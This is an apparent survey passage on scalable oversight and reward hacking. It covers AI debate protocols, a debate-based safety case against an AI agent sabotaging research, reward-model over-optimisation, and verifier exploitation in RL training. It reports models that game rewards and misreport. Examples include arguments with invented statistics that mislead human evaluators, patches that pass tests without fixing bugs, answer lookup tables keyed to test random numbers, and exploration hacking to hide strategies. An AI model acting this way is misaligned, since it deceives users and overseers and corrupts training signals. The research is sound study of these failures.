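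A judge can't reject every long argument that might hide a flaw, because honest arguments may look the same. One honest argument in these debates already had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to decide correctly. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, debate can establish only what that debater could itself verify. The problems debate can settle then shrink from PSPACE to MA, which is NP with a judge who may use random checks, so debate loses most of its advantage over a lone advocate. They expect the same problem in amplification, where a single hidden error can also spoil the combined answer.

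### Doubly efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) respond in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by considering only problems whose solution a person could verify by reading a complete argument, however long. The proposer writes out the whole argument, the critic names one step that it believes is wrong, and the judge checks that step. An honest critic can find any error by going through the steps one at a time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side wins with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

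Human judgements vary, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. In one example, the proposer reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out clearly flawed studies. It excludes one study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would call it flawed. If the critic objects, raters examine only that study, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The number of ratings grows with the square of K, which measures how strongly small changes in the raters' probabilities can affect the final result. With K = 1, the published protocol would need about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, so the theorem describes how the work grows but doesn't make the total small.

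The main limitation is that somebody has to write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may know something through a short chain of reasoning in its own terms, while a version people can check is far too long to produce. Debaters can then explore only part of the argument, which makes obfuscation possible again. The theorem also assumes that human judgement is the right standard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is wrong about some kinds of question, as people and reward models often are.

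### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to exploring a single path but no longer require the critic to find the error. The critic, which they call the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. The proposer (their "prover") answers the question, and the critic estimates the probability that the answer to the question is "yes".
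2. The proposer splits the claim into subclaims. It also says whether the critic's estimate for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the earlier estimate, the proposer gains if it predicted the direction of the difference and loses if it predicted the opposite.
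5. The proposer chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgement replaces the critic's new estimate.

Suppose a dishonest proposer offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The critic says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with its view that the main claim is false. Whichever subclaim the proposer picks is probably true, so the critic's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the proposer gains little. If the proposer does the same with that subclaim, the error shrinks to about one point.

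The main theorem has two parts. Completeness means that an honest proposer can secure a minimum reward against any critic, and soundness means that a proposer who often gives wrong answers cannot match it against a good critic. With d levels of splitting,

honest proposer's average reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

any proposer's average reward ≤ P(its answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η

Here ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims, and η is a margin that the critic can shrink by using more computation. If η is negligible, a proposer who is right 60% of the time earns at most 60% of what an honest proposer can earn.

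Completeness requires that the proposer can answer all of its own subclaims and that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, at every step, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in how an earlier version of the theorem defined stability.

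Soundness doesn't require stability, so the protocol should be more likely to reject a correct but fragile argument than to accept a false one. As a result, it may be useless for long proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and using debate for conclusions that draw on many pieces of evidence.

The soundness theorem proves that a good critic exists, but the proof constructs it with a procedure that needs the correct answers and so can't be run. Ordinary training would have to find such a critic some other way. The bound on the critic's computation also grows eightfold with each additional subclaim per step, so the proposer can offer only a few at a time.

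The judge may not need a critic if an argument is robust enough. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. They construct proofs that need only one advocate, for tasks whose result stays the same when a small share of the human judgements are wrong. Intuitively, the judge can spot-check the judgements. If a false result requires errors in more than 1% of them, 300 random checks will find at least one error about 95% of the time. A second result also covers tasks that a single wrong answer could overturn, but the oracle supplying the answers must then be a low-degree polynomial, a simple algebraic form into which a database can be converted.

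### From a good game to an honest system

These theorems describe the best strategies in a game, but developers need to know what a trained model will do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would have to be true for the theorems' results to carry over to a trained model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

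Their case needs a judge without large systematic errors, which debaters could learn to exploit. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and using it for most debates. Debate would still depend on a learned model of human judgement, as RLHF does, but the model would judge narrower questions. Buhl and colleagues therefore require evidence both that people judge these questions well and that the model predicts their judgements well. They also note that a debater could use a word in different senses in different branches of an argument, which a judge who sees only one branch would miss.

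Training also has to converge on good play. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because there are none to practice on, and one then wins by lying again. Even if training converges, it may reach strategies that are only locally best. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that ordinary training methods would find the right equilibrium in a reasonable time.

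A model could also interfere with its own training by exploration hacking, or avoiding strategies that would earn high reward so that training never reinforces them. For instance, a critic might never try a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One possible test for a proposer is to freeze it and keep training the critic against it. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was already playing as well as it could. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of reliable guarantees against exploration hacking a major gap in their case.

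Finally, honesty has to last after deployment. Even a perfect reward would not ensure this, because it scores what a model does in training and doesn't determine why the model does it. A model that values honesty could earn exactly the same reward as one that is honest only while it expects correction. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a model trained on a correct reward fails to follow the intended goal in new situations. Debate directly addresses only reward misspecification, in which the reward itself is wrong.

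Buhl and colleagues try to limit the damage from goal misgeneralisation by continuing debate training throughout deployment, so that dishonesty keeps lowering the agent's reward. They also restrict the agent to work where a few bad actions can't cause a disaster. If it takes 1,000 actions in a run and at most 0.1% are bad, it should take about one bad action per run on average, which is tolerable if sabotage would need 20. Bad actions could still cluster in one run despite the low average, so they would also reset the agent and its isolated data centre after each run to make coordination harder. This part of the argument fails where one bad action could be catastrophic, because retraining comes only after the damage.

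## Training experiments with learned reward models and AI judges

Theory does not determine how much quality a policy gains from a flawed reward before it starts to exploit the flaws, or how much it then loses. Researchers have measured both for learned reward models, and any alternative has to beat those results.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward model

Tracking true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and defined its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these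 labels and optimised a policy against each proxy by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations, and the distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain.

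For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

The constants in these examples are invented to illustrate the shape of the curves. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 6 answers gains about 0.75 standard deviations. The gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers, then falls to 0.75 with about 22,000 and to zero with about 24 million. For reinforcement learning with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gain is 0.6 at a divergence of 1, peaks near 1.5 at a divergence of 55, and falls to zero at about 400.

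In the real experiments too, reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly two methods optimise a reward. The methods look more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and apply this to answers that are already far too long. Random error alone would not explain the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise were normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real and the gold score would never decline.

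Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked higher. More data also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, though the team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

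Not every imperfect proxy produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every true score does no harm, because the proxy still ranks all outputs correctly.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge answer quality and found that Gao's formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

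### When the evaluators are people

A gold model differs from a human rater in that its labels are perfectly consistent and its score is correct by definition. A policy can therefore exploit errors in the proxy, but the gold model has none to exploit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the errors people make when an answer only appears to be what they want.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied those errors directly. In one task, a model based on Llama-2-7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators, who could also read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the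 program and write their own tests. The researchers compared the evaluators' verdicts with trusted answers or full test suites, for model outputs from before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task | Reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model trained on human judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
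| Questions | Reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After the model's training, evaluators approved most of the wrong answers to questions, so their accuracy on those answers was below chance. They weren't putting in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs afterward.

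The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators tended to write. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full suite. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the suite but usually failed the evaluators' first test.

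When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

Only the two question-answering runs tested a learned reward model. The programming reward came from a program that imitated how the students checked code, because there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. The evaluators also worked under time limits, and the models were small by current standards. Still, tricks that worked on a reward also worked on evaluators who had taken no part in the training.

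### Newer models and more data

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update suggests that the problem also affects large deployed models, but controlled measurements still come from much smaller models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

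They also derived a limit on what preference data can achieve. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and they reveal nothing about the rest. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average, so the achievable gain grows very slowly with more data.

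In the experiments, each proxy's highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M), as the limit suggests. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies M by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. The pattern held when the team added enough random noise to change a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fit about as well as √(log M), but M itself fit much worse.

A developer who collects more comparisons can therefore optimise somewhat harder, letting K grow with log(pM), but cannot expect the extra data to remove the peak. These results cover the height of the peak but not how far quality falls after it. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted sampled answers. They trained no policies and used no human labels.

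### Ensembles of reward models

A natural repair is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Taking the average is the simplest rule. A more cautious rule takes the lowest score, and others subtract a penalty when the models disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all of these are special or approximate cases of one formula:

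combined reward = −β · log(average of exp(−r/β))

where r is each model's score and β is the weight of the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. Suppose three models give an answer 5, 5 and −1. With a very large β, the combined reward is the average, 3. With β = 1 it is about 0.1, and as β approaches zero it falls to the lowest score, −1. An answer that scores 2 from all three models would lose to this one under averaging but beat it under the more cautious rules.

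None of these rules helps when every model makes the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the error that remains after averaging J models:

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

Here σ² is the error variance of one model and ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors. If ρ is 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more cannot bring it below 0.5σ², the variance from averaging just two models with independent errors.

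Developers also can't detect an error that all the models share by looking for disagreement among them. If every model overrates confident answers by one point, their scores are the same as if confident answers really were one point better. Developers need outside evidence of quality, such as audits, to tell these cases apart.

In an ensemble of reward models, the correlation between the models' errors matters more than the number of models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of n unbiased reward models falls short of the best achievable result by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Reward models trained on similar data are rarely unbiased in this sense. Afrin and Shihab describe 2023 experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially if their members differed before preference training. Some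 flawed responses still got high scores from every member.

### Filtering out irrelevant features

Another approach is meant to keep the reward model from learning irrelevant features. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each answer into a short internal representation before scoring it. The training objective rewards this representation for predicting human preferences and penalises it for keeping other information about the answer. For instance, if an answer's length adds little to the prediction once its content is taken into account, the penalty should remove information about length from the representation.

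Miao and colleagues found that, in this representation, over-optimised answers lay far from those the model gave before reinforcement learning. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary answers vary little. Penalising the distance during training gave better results than InfoRM alone, which already outperformed a standard reward model. Developers can also use a rise in the share of extreme outliers among the answers as a sign to stop training.

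The team tested this on four language models and 15 datasets, using GPT-4 to judge which answers were better and which were hacked. The measured gains therefore depend on GPT-4's judgments, which may share some of the reward model's biases. An outlier detector may also miss wrong answers that look ordinary, like the coherent but false arguments that fooled Wen's evaluators.

### Updating the reward model during training

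Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons, as the InstructGPT team did. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, the gold score should rise by β·d·log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that each round continues from the previous policy.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. After one round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every variant.

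Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds helped little when they had 70 million parameters, but worked almost as well as pooling the data when they had 160 million. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, which casts doubt on the assumption behind Gao's estimate. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger models.

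### Self-play against an AI judge

An AI judge can fail in different cases from a preference-trained reward model because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it passes on the judging model's blind spots. This matters for later comparisons because even Google DeepMind's debate study, which includes a pairwise-preference variant, uses an AI judge as its baseline.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B both write answers to school mathematics problems and judge them without the answer key, which Zhou used only to measure accuracy. Zhou then trained the model with DPO to prefer answers it had accepted over ones it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers that the original judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%.

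When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's verdicts did not inflate. The false positives were shorter on average than before training, so the policy had not simply learned to pad its answers.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer without reasoning at length, which left it with many wrong answers to make convincing. The gap between acceptance rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, because a judge can at most accept everything. When the policy could reason and was right 84% of the time, the gap was only about 9 percentage points. The effect also varied between runs, appearing in three out of five with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge.

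Best-of-n sampling produced the same inflation without changing any weights. For each of 120 programming problems, Zhou drew 16 programs from a small Qwen model and kept one that the same model, acting as judge, accepted. The share of selected programs that passed hidden tests was 27% with one program per problem and 29% with 16. Over the same range, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and this pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

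Adding judges didn't solve the problem. On the mathematics problems, Zhou combined judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families into a panel that accepted an answer only if all three did. After self-play against the Qwen judge alone, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers. Training directly against the panel raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge not used in training also accepted wrong answers more often. Optimisation had produced the shared error that Afrin and Shihab describe.

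The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to solve the problem before evaluating the answer. When told to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, with the policy's answer still in view, it accepted 1.2%. Zhou then trained the policy with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only exact matches. This judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers in the tests, but the policy's accuracy didn't improve.

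This remedy requires a judge that can do the task itself. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the mathematics problems when it reasoned, far more than the policy it was judging. On the programming problems, committing to a solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. The method also requires answers that can be compared exactly, which rules out most of the open-ended requests for which developers adopted reward models.

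## Training experiments with program-checked rewards

A program can check an answer without being able to solve the problem, as long as someone has supplied an answer key or a set of tests. Zhou's most reliable AI judge, by contrast, had to work out every answer itself. In RLVR, such programs determine the reward, mostly in mathematics and coding. The programs also make errors, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how much policies learn to exploit those errors.

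### How the training works

Most RLVR uses GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same prompt. The verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 or 0, and the algorithm computes its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

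*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. If a policy gives the four answers 79.637, 80.1, 12.4 and −33.05, an exact checker accepts only the first. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

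A looser checker that accepts any answer within 10% would also accept 80.1. The rewards would have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so both accepted answers would get an advantage of +1, and training would reinforce 80.1 as strongly as the right answer. If the checker accepted all four answers, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the problem.

### What a program ignores and what it misses

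Flattery earns nothing from a program that only compares two numbers, but the program may match answers too loosely or test too little.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, looked for such errors by fuzzing, which tests software with many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote faulty and strict verifiers for mathematics, code and structured commands to other software, then gave both kinds the same wrong answers. One faulty mathematics checker accepted any response in which the first number was the right one. One faulty code checker ran only the tests visible to the policy and accepted programs that printed the expected result without computing it. The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none.

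Ray planted the bugs behind these rates, so the rates don't show how often real verifiers fail. But math-verify, an existing open-source checker, had a milder version of the first bug. It accepted all ten responses that mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. Those acceptances may not be errors, since a more lenient grading rule might allow them.

Fuzzing also shows which repairs matter most. Requiring a marked final answer cut the faulty mathematics checker's false-positive rate from 83% to 23%, and stricter number matching then cut it to zero. For code, refusing printed output cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests brought it to zero. Both the fuzzing and the repairs can be done before training begins. However, Ray used simple search programs that chose among prepared answers, and trained no language model. A policy could find errors that the fuzzer's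 list of tricks doesn't include.

For some tasks, a program can check only part of what the user wants. It can count the words in a reply, for example, but can't judge whether the reply is useful. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier attempts to cover the rest by adding a learned reward model or an AI judge to the program's reward. This takes more computing power and reintroduces a model that the policy can learn to exploit.

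### How many coding tasks accept wrong work

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often real test suites accept wrong programs. The main audit covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests and an official fix for each. Rajan asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and counted a patch as an exploit only if it passed but behaved differently from the official fix on further inputs.

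| Attacking model | Tasks with an exploit | Tasks where the exploit fails to match the fix on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the official fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

One exploit was a patch that set the security options for a database connection only when the file names exactly matched those in the test. The last column is the stricter count, because a patch that differs from the official fix elsewhere may be a valid alternative.

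The comparison with the official fix matters because an audit can otherwise count real fixes as exploits. An earlier version of the audit put the first figure at 28.6%, but on three of the 14 tasks it counted, the only patches that passed were real fixes. The table also shows that the rate of exploitable tasks depends on the attacker, since a stronger one found exploits in far more of the same tasks. The bottom row is closest to ordinary training, where the policy never sees the official fix. The sample came from only two software projects.

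Even when a task's tests would pass an exploit, the submitted patch may not contain one. Rajan also examined 873 patches from the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Each had been included because it passed its tests. On a case described in the bug report, 19.4% behaved differently from the official fix, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. In two other training sets, the share judged wrong was 5.4% and 2.3%. No person checked these verdicts. One of the wrong patches detected the random numbers that the tests used and looked up the answers in a prepared table.

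### Training on weak and strong tests

An audit can't show what a policy learns from the wrong programs that get through. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang trained the same model on the same tasks twice, rewarding one policy for passing weak tests and the other for passing strong ones. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, which served as the weak tests. The strong tests were the roughly 105 more per exercise that a later project, MBPP+, generated, used without the originals.

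Zhang fixed the main analysis before the experiment and trained on 250 exercises for 400 policy updates. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang repeated each run with five random seeds, then repeated the whole experiment with two other small models. The final evaluation used the stronger tests to score both policies on 292 exercises they had not trained on.

The policy trained on strong tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance to treat any loss below 1.5 points as acceptable. That margin is generous because both policies improved by only 1.6 to 2.9 points over the starting model, depending on the benchmark. Even a loss of 0.75 points would be a sizeable part of that gain.

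The policy with weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training than the other policy, although it was no better on new exercises.

Some of the extra reward went to acceptable programs, because the stronger tests had errors too. In one exercise, programs had to find the length of the longest run of capital letters, and the additional tests expected 0 for "Aaa" instead of 1. Zhang therefore audited all 2,821 programs from the main model that had passed the weak tests and failed the strong ones. About 48% were actually wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. For the other two models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

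### Selection or learning

Zhang argues that training mostly selected errors the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests. False positives made up 14.5% of accepted programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. The three models produced the same kinds of wrong output before any training. On 9 of the 11 exercises that kept producing false positives, those outputs made up at least as large a share of the untrained model's false positives as of the trained model's.

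The wrong programs also looked like ordinary attempts with bugs that three tests failed to catch, rather than tricks. In the exercise with the most false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs differed from one another, whereas a policy that had found a loophole would probably repeat it. A search for known signs of cheating found none.

Training did sometimes reward such bugs. In about 12% of the groups where the weak tests accepted at least one program, every accepted program was a false positive, so GRPO reinforced only wrong programs. Zhang therefore trained two of the models for 800 steps to see whether the effect took longer to appear. False positives still didn't increase, although the results for one model couldn't rule out a moderate rise.

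Because the errors came from the starting model, a check that took little compute could predict where they would occur. Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise before training and measured what share of those accepted by the weak tests failed the strong ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives that appeared in training. On the exercises the check flagged, 46% of accepted programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the rest. A developer could use this check to decide which tests to repair first.

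### Experiments where exploitation grows

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern on logic puzzles about trains. The policy receives descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks only that the rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle, so a policy can skip the reasoning and list the eastbound trains by name.

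The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and the other with a stricter one that renamed all the trains before testing the rule. Renaming doesn't affect a real rule, but it makes a list of names useless. For the first copy, rewards under the two verifiers rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By the end, the original verifier gave it about 3.5 points more on a 10-point scale than the stricter one would have. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.

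This is good evidence that the loophole caused the behaviour, because only the verifier differed. However, the team made just one run of each kind. Nobody had taught the model to list trains. Longer training may also lead larger models to take such shortcuts. On 1,000 puzzles, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1, which had more RLVR in the same set-up, took 13. Among released models, GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts on harder puzzles and when it reasoned for longer.

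Egashira and colleagues deliberately added errors to an arithmetic checker to see which ones harm training most. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, which got about 20% of answers right at first and about 90% after training with an error-free checker. When the checker wrongly rejected some right answers, training was slower but reached a similar accuracy. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English, and the smaller model learned to answer in Chinese.

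Wrongly accepted answers did lasting harm. When the checker accepted any number close enough to the right one, the policy moved toward the checker's false positives, as in the equations of Moya and colleagues. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy gave. All the answers in a group then earned the same reward, and accuracy stopped improving well below its usual level.

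Other checkers accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic, so accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code and made up the output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues tested many three-token phrases and found that accuracy collapsed when a phrase was common at the start of training and usually appeared in wrong answers. If such a phrase was rare at the start of training, it tended to disappear.

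The checker's initial error rate therefore couldn't predict how much its errors would harm training. In one test, the team made a loose checker stricter by having it accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. The stricter checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the trained policy did worse, probably because it learned to aim too high or too low.

When accuracy had only levelled off, using an exact checker on one step in ten restored most of the lost progress. Preventing a collapse required using it on every other step. Even then, the policy usually kept the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

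### Tricks that work on many tasks

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest why the results differ. When a policy gives a wrong answer, the verifier may accept it on one prompt and reject it on others. The same parameters produce all the policy's answers, so each rejection also makes that answer less likely on the prompt where the verifier accepts it. A trick that works on only one prompt should therefore become less common, but no rejections counteract a trick that works on every prompt.

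One experiment used a model of about 100,000 parameters that answered 64 multiplication problems. The verifier always accepted one particular wrong answer for each problem, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After GRPO training, this share fell by about 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, and rose by 66 percentage points when the same wrong answer worked on all of them. The verifier's false-positive rate was the same in both cases. The effect disappeared when each problem had a separate copy of the model, so that no parameters were shared.

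This changes which errors a developer should repair first. Li and colleagues started from one model with both kinds of error and compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrong answers from the accepted set. Removing the shared wrong answer made the trained policy 8 percentage points more accurate than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate.

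The experiment differs greatly from ordinary language-model training because its answers had only two digits and the team taught the model the wrong answers beforehand. The results also depended on the learning rate, and even the scattered errors grew when the steps were very large. Li and colleagues offer their explanation of the earlier studies as a hypothesis, and it fits Zhang's results only partly. Under this hypothesis, bugs specific to one exercise should have become rarer, but Zhang found they stayed about as common as before.

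### Random errors and random rewards

Random errors are much less harmful than errors a policy can learn to trigger. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MBPP. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result in a randomly chosen fraction of groups, drawing new groups each time. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of the score from clean training. The drop was about two points at 30% and large from 40% upward.

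In GRPO, reversing all the rewards in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage becomes (1 − 2p) times its normal value. At p = 0.2, it keeps its sign and 60% of its size, and at p = 0.5 it is zero. The policy can't learn to cause these reversals because they don't depend on what it writes.

The small losses are uncertain because the evaluation used only 90 exercises. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues also say that the random errors in their experiments don't represent persistent blind spots.

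An AI judge then replaced the test program, reading each program and predicting which tests it would pass. This is the only experiment in this section that compares a program-checked reward with an AI judge, and none of the experiments uses a reward model trained on human preferences. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 when it was trained with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each judge was used in only one run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

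Egashira and colleagues describe a similar result from Huang and colleagues, who in 2025 compared rule-based programs with language models as checkers of mathematics answers. The language models were more accurate on a fixed set of answers, partly because rules can reject a right answer in an unexpected format. But policies exploited the language models more easily during training and ended up worse.

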